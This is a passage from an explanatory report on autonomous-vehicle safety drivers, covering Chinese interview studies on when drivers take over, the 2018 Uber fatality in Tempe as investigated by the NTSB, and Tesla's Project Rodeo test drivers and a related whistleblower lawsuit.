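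A software update or hardware change can make that experience out of date. One driver said the engineers usually gave only a rough description of the new version and did not know themselves when it might go wrong. Another remembered a version with many strange problems that the engineers couldn't explain. A third took a car out after a remote engineer told him a fault was fixed, but it wasn't, and he nearly hit an obstacle. The drivers had no standard for checking their new understanding of the car, so they checked it in traffic. Companies also paid less attention to experienced drivers' understanding, although each new version made those drivers novices again in some respects.

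Some of these problems may come from unstable test systems and limited resources rather than careless engineers. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine experts in developing and testing automated driving, each from a different company, in six countries including China. The experts described system faults that interrupted tests and forced repeated restarts. One of the Chinese experts described critical failures that occurred only occasionally and were hard to reproduce under identical conditions. Another had trouble getting complete logs from the vehicles. Schedules and limited equipment sometimes led teams to accept known limitations. An engineer working in these conditions may give the driver a vague briefing because nobody knows anything more precise.

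Companies could make more use of what drivers know. Much of the participants' technical knowledge came from chatting with engineers during tests, and depended on whether the engineer liked to explain things. One driver kept his theories about a fault to himself until he was certain, because he was not an engineer and might be wrong. Another was afraid to ask his boss simple questions in case he looked incompetent. A third had reported several times that the car had trouble at a certain intersection, but the problem continued.

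Telling drivers that a fault has been fixed when it hasn't is worse than failing to tell them about a real fix. They may wait too long to take over, as nearly happened after the remote repair, whereas drivers who don't know about a fix may take over needlessly. A company that isn't sure a fix has worked would do better to tell its drivers to assume the fault is still there.

### Mileage, accidents and licence points

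The companies commonly judged drivers by mileage, working hours and accident rate, and took the accident rate most seriously. Eight participants said that an accident could lead to punishment or dismissal. Unless a company counts only automated miles, judging drivers by mileage gives them no obvious reason to delay a takeover, since the car covers the same distance whoever is driving. Judging them by accident rate gives them a strong reason to take over early. At a company that wants patient testing, this may conflict with the engineers' wish to see what the car does.

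Using takeovers as a measure of progress could, on the other hand, discourage drivers from taking over. The experts interviewed by Song and colleagues evaluate their systems using measures including interventions, collisions, success rates and comfort. Neither set of interviews establishes how often drivers hold back to keep the count low.

Drivers were not held responsible for accidents that other road users caused. If the driver or the automated driving system was at fault, the company might warn or penalize the driver. Two-thirds of the participants thought their company assigned responsibility unfairly. One company had a zero-tolerance policy because it employed safety drivers to prevent accidents and therefore considered any accident their responsibility. At another, experienced drivers took responsibility for accidents involving the newcomers they had trained.

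The traffic police could also penalise safety drivers for the system's violations. At the time of the interviews, Chinese traffic law did not recognise the automated driving system as a party that could be responsible, so if the system broke a traffic rule, the safety driver lost licence points. Companies paid drivers some compensation but couldn't restore the points. A bad record could also hurt a driver's chances of getting other driving work, which mattered a good deal to people who had always made their living by driving.

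This gives the driver a reason to take over when the car is about to break a rule, even if nobody is in danger. Taking over makes sense for a driver with few licence points left, but the engineers then learn less about how the car handles that rule.

Some of the pressure on safety drivers came from overly cautious cars. Participants said the companies programmed the cars to avoid hitting anything, which made them slow, quick to stop and likely to be hit from behind. Safety drivers therefore had to watch the mirrors as well as the road ahead, which novices found difficult. Other motorists made this worse by deliberately stopping in front of the test car to see how it would react. Braking at every doubt is unsafe with a lorry close behind, so safety drivers sometimes need to take over by accelerating.

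### Blame for acting and blame for waiting

One participant said that a driver can be blamed for a crash whether or not they take over just before it. The company may find that a driver who took over but still crashed helped to cause the crash, or that a driver who did nothing failed to do the job. Another pointed out that a driver will almost always grab the controls by instinct at the last moment, which makes it hard to work out afterwards who caused what.

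Some companies tried to be fairer. They took full responsibility for a collision if the automated driving system was in control and no human had interfered. Chu and colleagues noticed that this rule raises an awkward question, whether the driver should still intervene when a crash is coming. The takeover rule from earlier assumed that a takeover always works. To handle this case, let s be the chance that taking over prevents the crash, C_m the cost to the driver of a crash in which the driver did nothing, and C_t the cost of a crash after a takeover. When a crash is otherwise certain, taking over is the cheaper choice if

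C_m > (1 − s) × C_t.

Suppose the car will crash unless the driver takes over, a takeover has a 50% chance of preventing the crash, and the driver's loss from a crash is 99 whether or not the driver intervened. The expected loss is 99 from waiting and 0.5 × 99 = 49.5 from taking over, so the driver should take over. Now suppose the company forgives drivers who did not intervene, so that the loss from a crash without a takeover is only 20, mainly for the risk of injury. The expected loss from waiting falls to 20, while the expected loss from taking over is still 49.5. A driver who considered only these losses would let the car crash unless the takeover had a better than 80% chance of success.

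In this example, which uses invented numbers, blaming drivers whether they take over or wait is unfair, but it leaves them with a good reason to try taking over. The more lenient policy removes the unfairness for drivers who wait, but also gives them a reason to keep waiting. A company could avoid both problems by also forgiving honest takeovers that fail, which would lower C_t as well.

The participants said they would intervene regardless. "I can't watch the car go into an accident," one said. Another said the same but didn't know what his colleagues thought. A third doubted that his company would let him off if he did nothing. Anyone would find it hard to tell a stranger that they would let a preventable crash happen to protect their record, so these answers probably understate the policy's influence. Such incentives are also likely to have more influence a few seconds earlier, when the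 driver still has time to think about them.

### Attention that seems to grow

Twenty-four of the 26 participants said that supervising the car took much more attention than driving it. Few had noticed their attention slipping, even over long periods, and some felt that it sharpened the longer they drove, although one would expect it to decline because of the vigilance decrement.

Chu and colleagues offer several explanations. The drivers had regular breaks and typically spent no more than an hour at the wheel at a time, about half the limit at the American companies described earlier. They worked on city streets, where there is always something to look at. A lapse could injure them or get them fired, whereas a participant in a simulator knows that nothing bad will happen. Their companies also asked them to watch the road and make decisions in parallel with the car, rather than leave part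 of the watching to it. The drivers were also trained professionals whom the companies had picked for their reactions.

The researchers add that drivers may have been unwilling to admit to lapses. That seems a serious possibility, because drivers at one company were responsible for a crash if they had been distracted, fallen asleep or used a phone beforehand, and the interviewers had reached some participants through people they knew. The nine who had left their jobs had less to fear, so it would help to know whether their answers differed from those of the 17 who had not left.

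Even honest drivers may misjudge their own attention. Attention can mean the effort people make or the proportion of hazards they notice, and they directly experience only the effort. One participant said he became more tense the longer he drove, and another said the work left him very tired by the end of the day. Both could be trying harder and noticing less. Drivers also rarely find out about the hazards they missed, since most have no consequences.

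The limited interview evidence from later work points to a different problem. *Inside AV safety*, a summary by the outsourcing company TaskUs of its own interviews with field operators, describes long waits that make it hard to stay alert, followed by sudden emergencies that cause stress and fatigue. Some of these operators also help passengers and look after vehicles at the roadside, so their waiting is not the same as supervising a moving car. The summary doesn't give the number of interviews, and TaskUs does business in the field. The summary therefore supports little more than caution about extending the Chinese drivers' account to quieter work.

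### Takeovers in the logs

Two Chinese studies of recorded takeovers allow a partial check on the interviews. In *Autonomous Driving Road Test Risk Scenario Inference Based on Counterfactual Analysis* (2025), Tu, Liu and colleagues examined 700 takeovers from tests of automated cars and trucks in 2021 and 2022, about the same time as the interviews. They had 20 seconds of data from before and after each takeover, including video of the driver. They sorted the takeovers into three types. In the first, the driver saw a danger and acted to avoid it. In the second, there was no risk of a collision, but the driver did not trust the car to manage. In the third, the driver thought the car could do better, for instance by going faster.

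For each feature of a scene, the researchers calculated an index, which is its frequency in one type of takeover divided by its frequency in all takeovers, times 100. A direct risk of collision scored 219.4 among the danger takeovers, and the absence of such a risk scored 40.1. If r is the share of all takeovers with a direct collision risk, then

2.194 × r + 0.401 × (1 − r) = 1,

which makes r about one third. In roughly two out of three takeovers, then, no collision was directly threatening. This fits the interviews well. It suggests that drivers make most of their takeovers in the calmer situations where, by their own account, they listen to the company.

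By the same calculation, about 73% of the danger takeovers and 30% of the distrust takeovers involved a direct collision risk. The second figure conflicts with the definition of a distrust takeover, which rules out a collision risk. Perhaps the categories don't separate whether there was danger from whether the driver took over because of it.

Tu and colleagues also simulated what might have happened if the driver had not taken over. In one scene, a driver had taken over out of distrust as traffic merged on an expressway. The simulated car got through, but the simulated truck hit another vehicle. In a scene from the danger group, with heavy traffic, both simulated vehicles braked and drove on safely. The takeover that looked like nervousness might therefore have prevented a crash, and the one that looked urgent might have been unnecessary. These results support only limited conclusions, because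 the detailed results cover one scene of each type and the researchers used a driving model that they had trained on the road data. Waymo's replays, by contrast, ran the software that had been in the car.

The other study, Tu and Wang's *Analysis of drivers′ intervention behavior in autonomous truck road testing*, covers only trucks. It sorted 778 takeovers in the same way and found that danger and distrust together accounted for more than 80%. Drivers responding to danger mostly braked or accelerated sharply, while those who distrusted the system more often steered or took control smoothly. Tu and Wang conclude that ensuring safety was still the drivers' main aim. They may be right, but the percentage is weak support for that conclusion. Drivers whose company had told them to be patient would take over less often, and danger and distrust could still account for 80% of their takeovers.

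Neither study records what the employers had told the drivers, and the central finding of the interviews can't be tested without that information. A company with several test sites could test it fairly easily by comparing its sites on how soon drivers take over in similar scenes and what managers ask of them.

Research on private owners is easier to find because many of them film their drives. Song and Shangguan (2024), in *The Moment That The Driver Takes*, analysed YouTube videos and found that drivers typically took over when the car got too close to the one in front, drove at the wrong speed for the place, misread the lanes or failed to give way to a pedestrian. Passero, in *Assessing Safety in Practice*, studied 87 left turns by users of Tesla's test software, who judged manoeuvres by degrees, for example as "not unsafe", rather than simply as safe or unsafe. Both studies support the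 idea that people anticipate trouble from how the car is moving and take over after their doubts have grown. But these owners had no manager and no appraisal, so the studies don't show how working for an employer affects the decision.

The German shuttle company MOIA (2025) published an interview with one of its Hamburg safety drivers, who talked about the challenge of letting go of the wheel. This matches the early fears of some Chinese drivers, one of whom had been scared even to get into the car. However, the interview is company publicity about a single employee, so it is not evidence of what safety drivers find hard in general.

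### The law after 2022

When Chu and colleagues held their interviews, Chinese rules required a human driver to supervise every test on public roads, whatever the level of automation. Their account of licence points and legal responsibility dates from then and may not reflect current law. The rules for safety drivers have since developed, but they still do not clearly settle who is responsible for a failed takeover.

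CTS's *智能网联汽车运行安全保障人员能力要求与培训考核规范* (2025), a Chinese association standard for people who keep automated vehicles safe in operation, sets out the knowledge and skills they need and how to train and assess them. Its stated reason is that tests and trials have spread to more areas and more kinds of vehicle, which demands much more of the staff. A common standard could help with the uneven training that the participants described. It is not a law, though, and drivers who have passed an assessment still need to be told what changed in the latest software update.

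The job is also starting to move out of the car. In August 2024 the transport association 中国交通运输协会 (2025) approved work on a standard for remote safety operators, who supervise robotaxis from elsewhere. Several of the reasons drivers gave for staying alert would not apply to these operators. A remote operator can't be hurt in a crash, and the instinct to grab the wheel, which many participants said they relied on, may be weaker in front of a screen.

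Safety drivers' criminal liability remains in dispute. Yang (2025), in *Safety Operator's Negligence Liability in the Event of A Failed Man-Machine Co-Pilot*, discusses deaths that followed a failed takeover and asks whether the safety driver can invoke the principle of reliance. Under this principle, people who share a task may normally trust one another to do their parts, and are not negligent merely because someone else fails. Lawyers disagree about whether it can apply when the other party is a machine. Those who think it can hold that failing to take over is still unlawful, but that a court may excuse the driver if relying on the car was reasonable, given the level of automation, the driver, and how the car and driver communicated.

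Having relied on the car is an awkward defence for a safety driver, whom the company employs because nobody can yet rely on it. American prosecutors had already charged the safety driver after Uber's fatal crash in Tempe. The defence looks stronger if the employer encouraged the driver to rely on the car. A driver whose company had asked for fewer takeovers, and whose engineer had just said that the fault was fixed, could argue that the job required them to wait.

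## Uber's test programme and the 2018 death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. It was the first recorded case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down when she should have been watching the road, so she could hardly have argued that her job required her to wait and see what the car would do. Her inattention explains why she didn't brake, but not why the car didn't brake either, although its sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, or why nobody at Uber had noticed that Vasquez wasn't watching the road.

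The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent future ones and does not assign legal blame.

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's automated driving system. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The road was dry and had street lights. Herzberg was crossing from the left, where there was no crosswalk, as the car approached in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph.

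| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
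| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors tracked Herzberg until the collision, but each time the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no past movement, even though she was walking steadily across the road. It assumed that unknown objects were stationary and that vehicles and bicycles would usually follow their lane. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

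The car planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and only hard braking could have prevented the crash. The software then delayed its response for one second, as Uber had designed it to. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and started to plan a gradual slowdown. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car hit her at 39 mph, having slowed slightly only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

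### Why the car did not brake

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It applied whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³ (a measure called jerk). During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, while the safety driver had a chance to take over. Uber told investigators it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily.

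The car gave no alert when the one-second delay began, so the delay could only help a driver who had already seen the danger. When the delay ended, the car braked as hard as Uber allowed if that would still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded the alert and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

Removing the delay would not have been enough, because of the limit on jerk. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², and the car had only 1.2 seconds left. By a rough calculation, a car that started braking at once within those limits would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph. Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

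The Volvo also came with its own factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies said the two sets of radar might interfere and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track and found that the standard car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly. In Volvo's simulation, the warning came 2.5 seconds before impact.

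Uber had reason to worry about needless braking. Its records list 37 crashes and incidents involving cars in automated mode over the previous year and a half, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. Software that is slow to brake can be acceptable if the safety driver brakes quickly. But according to the NTSB, Uber also set a high threshold for drivers, expecting them to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was imminent, and not because the system had made an error or misclassified something.

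### What an attentive driver could have done

Tempe's police chief initially called the crash unavoidable, but the police later concluded that it was "entirely avoidable". The dashboard video they released, which shows Herzberg emerging from darkness about two seconds before the impact, was misleading. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see much better than the footage suggests. In a police test, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague standing at the edge of the road with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

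The car came out of a curve 243 feet and 3.9 seconds before it hit Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of that point. This estimate seems cautious, because it subtracts the full 2.1 seconds that the car needed to stop. A braking car covers only half as much road in that time as one travelling at a steady speed, so the driver could have started braking as late as about 1.1 seconds before impact, or some 2.8 seconds after the curve. With the reaction time of 1.5 seconds assumed earlier, the driver would have had 1.3 seconds to decide whether to take over.

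Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it, which was too late. A driver watching the road would probably have saved Herzberg's life, but with little time to spare. The 0.8-second delay among high-trust drivers on the Volvo test track would have taken more than half the time available to decide.

### One person in the car

When Vasquez joined Uber in June 2017, its test cars carried two people. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, while the other monitored the car's path on a laptop and noted anything unusual. Uber combined the two jobs in September and October. It had installed a tablet that let the driver record an event with one or two touches, and it wanted more cars on the road. Vasquez had started her training as the note-taker and switched to working alone on 25 October.

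Some employees objected on safety grounds, according to a New York Times report cited by Fortune (2018) days after the crash. An Uber spokesman replied that the second person had been there for data work, not safety. Someone busy with a laptop can't watch the road full-time, but would have noticed a colleague watching television, and few people would try it with a co-worker in the next seat. The NTSB also regarded the second employee as a reminder of the driver's responsibilities and another pair of eyes. It pointed out that the tablet gave the remaining driver an official reason to look away from the road. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two people per car.

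The work was repetitive. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times in automated mode. She worked at night, and on her previous shift she had started at 8 p.m. and got home at 3:15 a.m. Uber allowed up to ten hours of driving and required a break only after four and a half hours, but recommended one every two and a half. Argo AI's drivers had to stop every two hours.

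Long hours don't explain this crash well, however. Vasquez had been driving for about 45 minutes, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. Her longest look away from the road, 26.5 seconds, came on the first lap. She had also taken out her phone and put it in the centre console before the car left the garage, so her inattention was more likely a habit than a vigilance decrement that developed during the shift.

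The NTSB calls such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. This is a little surprising, since Uber's system did not work well. In March 2018 the company was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per intervention. At that rate, Vasquez's 73 laps, or about 820 miles, would have included some 63 interventions. The failures she experienced evidently weren't enough to keep her alert. Perhaps most were harmless, or happened in places where she had learnt to expect them. We also can't determine from camera footage and phone records whether she trusted the car or was just bored.

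### Cameras that managers rarely checked

Uber prohibited drivers from using phones, and its disciplinary policy made dismissal the penalty. Trainers explained the rule in the first week, but it was part of a longer booklet and drivers didn't have to sign it separately. A camera in each car filmed the driver. Managers said they checked the recordings at random, but Uber could not document how often and acknowledged that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of misconduct.

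Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and, despite the stated penalty, retrained the other nine. Because it didn't keep records of checks that found nothing, nobody can work out how common phone use was. The 18 cases do show that managers knew about the problem before the crash.

Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez. No colleague had reported her, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. Uber had encouraged its drivers to report one another, but once they worked alone, no one else was in the car to do so. On her last drive, Vasquez looked down at the bottom of the console for 34% of the time the car was moving, so a manager who watched a few minutes of that drive would probably have noticed.

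### Intervention targets and a planned demonstration

Uber was counting interventions at least a year before the death in Tempe. *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*, a BuzzFeed News report on leaked company figures, says the cars averaged about 0.67 and 1.3 miles per intervention on two Arizona routes during one week in March 2017. Uber also measured the miles between takeovers that prevented possible harm and between "bad experiences", which included harsh braking, according to IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*.

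The target of 13 miles comes from the New York Times, which obtained 100 pages of company documents and spoke to two people who were not allowed to talk publicly. According to the Times report, quoted in Slashdot's *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*, the cars had trouble at construction sites and beside tall vehicles. The report compares Uber's target with the nearly 5,600 miles that Waymo averaged in California, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Google had told California's regulator that its earlier figures for the project left out many thousands of routine disengagements a year. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from different counting.

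The report also described pressure to launch a driverless service by the end of 2018 and to impress Uber's executives. Dara Khosrowshahi, the new chief executive, was due to visit Arizona in April, according to 12News. He had considered closing the self-driving project, and the Arizona team wanted to take him on a ride without human intervention. This part of the Times report, quoted by Boing Boing (2018), relies on unnamed people familiar with his thinking and with the company's operations in Phoenix. The account is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the intervention figures, which come from company documents.

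A target like this can discourage takeovers, especially as Uber's drivers used a tablet in the car to classify each one as a response to a potentially hazardous situation or to odd behaviour by the car. But none of these accounts shows that Uber told drivers to intervene less to meet the target. The target also can't explain why Vasquez failed to act, since she didn't see Herzberg until about a second before the impact at the earliest.

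The pressure could instead have affected the crash through the software. Action suppression reduced sudden braking, which Uber counted as a bad experience and which would have spoilt a demonstration ride. But no document described in these reports links the design to the ride, and the reason Uber gave, false alarms, would be enough to explain it.

### Robbie Miller's warning

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, sent an 890-word email to the head of the self-driving unit, its vice president of software and five other executives and lawyers. The Information published the email in December 2018 in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that The Information also checked the email's claims with current and former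 employees. The email is the most useful press evidence on working conditions because it has a named author and predates the crash.

Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of mistakes by the driver or the technology. He said a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February. He complained that Uber hadn't promptly investigated several incidents, including one in which a car drove along a pavement, and that drivers took control every one to three miles, Smart Cities Dive reported. He thought Uber trained its drivers poorly and kept some who repeatedly made mistakes. He proposed putting a second person back in every car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). He left Uber the same month.

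Some of Miller's claims are hard to reconcile with other records. Damage every other day would mean about 14 cases in February alone, while the NTSB lists 37 crashes and incidents over a year and a half. The NTSB counted only cars in automated mode, so Miller may have included manual driving and minor scrapes. His figure of one to three miles per takeover may also include routine takeovers that Uber left out of its 13-mile target. His complaint about discipline is easier to support, since Uber kept half of the drivers it caught using phones.

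Fortune (2018) reported in December that Uber had told The Information its team remained committed to safety improvements. Five days would have been a short time to restore two-person crews across the fleet, though Uber could have stopped testing in a day, as it did after the crash. The email is better evidence that Uber's managers had been told about the problems than that they could have prevented this death.

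### What the investigators concluded

The NTSB named as the probable cause Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures by Uber:

- inadequate assessment of safety risks
- ineffective oversight of its drivers
- a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency

It attributed all three to a poor safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, did that job as well.

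The NTSB also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. A blood test had found methamphetamine, which may have affected her judgement. Signs prohibited crossing there, but the central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks. Uber had good reason to expect people to cross at such places, and had prepared its drivers for this better than its software. Its training used motorised dummies to prepare drivers for jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers routinely.

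### The phone and the prosecution

Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone had been in her bag, that her work phone had been on the passenger seat, and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. But the tablet's data show that she had not touched it for the previous 19 minutes. Records from a streaming service show the television talent show *The Voice* playing continuously on her account from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The in-car video shows her putting a phone in the console, and the police thought she seemed to smile or laugh at times as she looked down.

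The streaming records show that the programme was playing, but not whether she was watching it. Her lawyers later said that it was playing on her personal phone while she looked at a work messaging program on the company's phone. This differs from her first account, and she would still have been looking away from the road. If true, though, it would affect Uber's share of the responsibility, because she would have been distracted by her work rather than neglecting it to watch a talent show.

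The local county attorney had earlier worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving, so passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019, prosecutors there found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and recommended further investigation of Vasquez. Prosecutors later charged her with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

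### Distraction and organisational failure

The case against Vasquez is that she knew the rule, had been trained, and would probably have prevented the death by watching the road. Uber did not instruct her to watch a programme or to look away for 26 seconds. Many other drivers did the same job on the same route without killing anyone, so the working conditions did not make the crash inevitable.

But the safety driver's distraction explains only her own failure. Uber had installed a camera that could have revealed it, but rarely checked the recordings. The company had removed the second operator, who might have stopped it, and switched off the car's factory-fitted automatic braking, which might have compensated for it. In exactly this kind of emergency, Uber's software also left the driver to act without warning her in time. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement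 that the crash was predictable and avoidable, and described both Uber's management and its driver as complacent.

The organisational explanation also accounts better for the other 18 drivers caught breaking the phone rule. Uber caught that many with infrequent checks, so replacing Vasquez would have reduced the risk only somewhat. Uber could fairly have blamed the crash on a bad employee only if no one else had broken the rule. Among some 250 safety drivers in Tempe, a few will be distracted on any given night, so a test programme needs to be safe even when a driver is distracted.

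Both explanations can be true, because any one of several changes could have prevented the death. A court decides whether a particular person committed an offence, while the NTSB looks for ways to prevent another crash, so the guilty plea does not mean that Uber's test programme was sound. Streetsblog USA reported that Uber acknowledged underestimating how difficult the drivers' task was.

The crash is less informative about when an attentive driver decides to take over, because Vasquez saw no sign of danger until it was too late. Uber's working conditions affected the crash mainly through their effect on her ability to notice a hazard, and any pressure to avoid interventions probably had little effect.

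### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, each car carried two people. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Drivers could spend at most four hours per shift behind the wheel, with a break after two. They signed the phone policy separately, and any employee could ask for testing to stop. Uber also set up a safety department independent of the engineers.

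The chime is probably the most important of these changes for a driver like Vasquez. Uber had already threatened to dismiss drivers for using phones, but drivers had little reason to expect that anyone would find out. With the new cameras, a driver who looked down for five seconds could expect an immediate warning and a conversation with a supervisor.

Uber's engineers changed the software so that it kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. They also got Volvo's emergency braking to work alongside Uber's system by changing the frequency of Uber's radars and setting which system had priority, so the conflict between the two had been solvable. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. The result is encouraging, but the engineers already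 knew about the crash when they wrote the software.

Uber also gradually removed action suppression and reported no increase in false alarms. By then, its cars were driving at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. Those conditions make needless braking less dangerous, but they also make the result weak evidence that Uber could have done without suppression at 45 mph.

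## Tesla's instructions and staffing for test drivers

Tesla employs drivers to test new versions of Full Self-Driving (FSD), software it also sells to car owners. Despite the name, owners must supervise FSD and be ready to take over. Uber expected its safety drivers to step in during an emergency only if a collision was imminent, and some of Tesla's test drivers have described a similar rule. Tesla's rule was also meant to let the company see more of the software's mistakes.

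### Project Rodeo

In October 2024, Business Insider reported on a group of these employees known as Project Rodeo. According to Electrek, Business Insider interviewed nine test drivers, who said they sometimes faced dangerous situations. The Drive's *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever* describes the group as trained to push Tesla's software to its limits.

The "critical intervention" drivers did the most contentious work. They had to let the software continue after it made a mistake and wait until the last minute to take over, according to Telematics Wire's *Tesla's project Rodeo uses high-risk autonomous vehicle testing* (2024). Several said they felt under pressure.

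Critical intervention drivers may know that the car has made a mistake and still let it continue, because that is their job, whereas the people on Volvo's test track mostly waited because they trusted the car to avoid the object. Better training about the system's limits wouldn't make critical intervention drivers act sooner. Some Chinese companies also asked drivers to take over later, but those drivers described a general preference for patience rather than a specialised role.

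Nine interviews can't show how many of Tesla's test drivers worked this way, and later reports differ on which drivers did. The Next Web's *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston* says that Rodeo drivers in general deliberately got cars into dangerous situations and intervened at the last possible moment, whereas Telematics Wire says this only of the critical intervention drivers. If Telematics Wire is right, some Project Rodeo drivers may not have been told to wait before intervening.

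### The last possible moment

Drivers need a margin because they can only estimate the last moment at which taking over would still work. The margin is the time they aim to leave between taking over and that moment.

Suppose a driver's timing varies around the intended moment along a bell curve, with a standard deviation of half a second. The margin then determines how many takeovers come too late:

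| Intended margin | Takeovers that come too late, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 1 |
| 1 second | 23 |
| 0.5 seconds | 159 |
| None | 500 |

Cutting the margin from 1.5 seconds to 1 second gives the engineers half a second more to observe but makes a late takeover about 17 times as likely. A driver who aims for the last possible moment, with no margin, takes over too late half the time.

The half-second is an invented figure, and a late takeover doesn't always end in a crash, since the other road user may brake or swerve. But some real responses are much slower than usual, so the larger margins are probably less safe than they appear in the table.

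How often a driver takes over too late depends heavily on skill. If the standard deviation of takeover timing is only a quarter of a second, a driver with a one-second margin is too late about 3 times in 100,000. A company could defend having its drivers take over late by showing that they time it very accurately, but it would have to measure how much time they usually have left.

### Why developers want to see the failure

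The developer argues that engineers can't fix a failure they haven't seen. If a fault appears once every 100,000 miles and the test fleet drives 10,000 miles a week, the engineers get about five examples a year. If the driver takes over at the first odd movement each time, none of the recordings will show the full failure.

Late takeovers may also be useful for training the software. The Next Web says that the Rodeo drivers' interventions generated training data for FSD. Training a system on human driving requires examples of people recovering from dangerous situations, and careful drivers provide few because they are rarely in such situations.

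However, engineers can also learn from an early takeover. A former employee told The Information that Tesla's Autopilot team noticed customers frequently taking control in the Sunset, a San Francisco neighbourhood where the cars often hesitated when turning left. Tesla sent dozens of test drivers there while its engineers rolled out quick updates to the test cars. The customers' takeovers showed where the problem was, without anyone having to wait for a near miss. The test drivers could then study it on purpose. That is a reasonable argument for having them see failures, but it doesn't require them to wait until the last moment to take over.

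Former employees who reviewed FSD footage said the clips frequently showed the system making mistakes, according to TechSpot. Tesla can also stage rare and difficult scenarios in controlled environments, as it did in 16 videos described by TeslaMagz. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said events seen in customers' cars had inspired these tests. Replaying takeovers in simulation is another alternative to waiting for unusual events in traffic.

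The case for waiting to take over on public roads is therefore strongest for failures that are too rare to have been recorded and too strange to reproduce. But a driver can't tell whether a mistake is one of these as it happens. An instruction to wait after any mistake also covers common ones, such as clumsy left turns, that engineers have already seen many times and have much less to learn from.

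### The Medrano lawsuit

On 27 July 2026, Javier Medrano, a former manager of Tesla's test operation in Houston, sued the company in federal court, alleging that it fired him for raising safety concerns. Pulzo's *Escándalo en Tesla*, which draws on a report in The Independent, describes the complaint in detail.

Medrano joined Tesla in October 2023 and says he became the only operations manager for the Houston tests eight months later. According to the complaint, Tesla's Autopilot director had said in May 2024 that there should be about one lead for every 15 drivers. Medrano alleges that Tesla then expanded the Houston team from 15 to 38 operators, who worked in three shifts around the clock, without giving him another lead. He says he worked 60 to 80 hours a week and was on call at weekends.

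He says he asked for help several times. In March 2025 he sent what he called an S.O.S., asking for another team leader and a week or two off. According to The Next Web, he also alleges that a human resources representative told him to set his phone to Do Not Disturb if he didn't want calls during test shifts.

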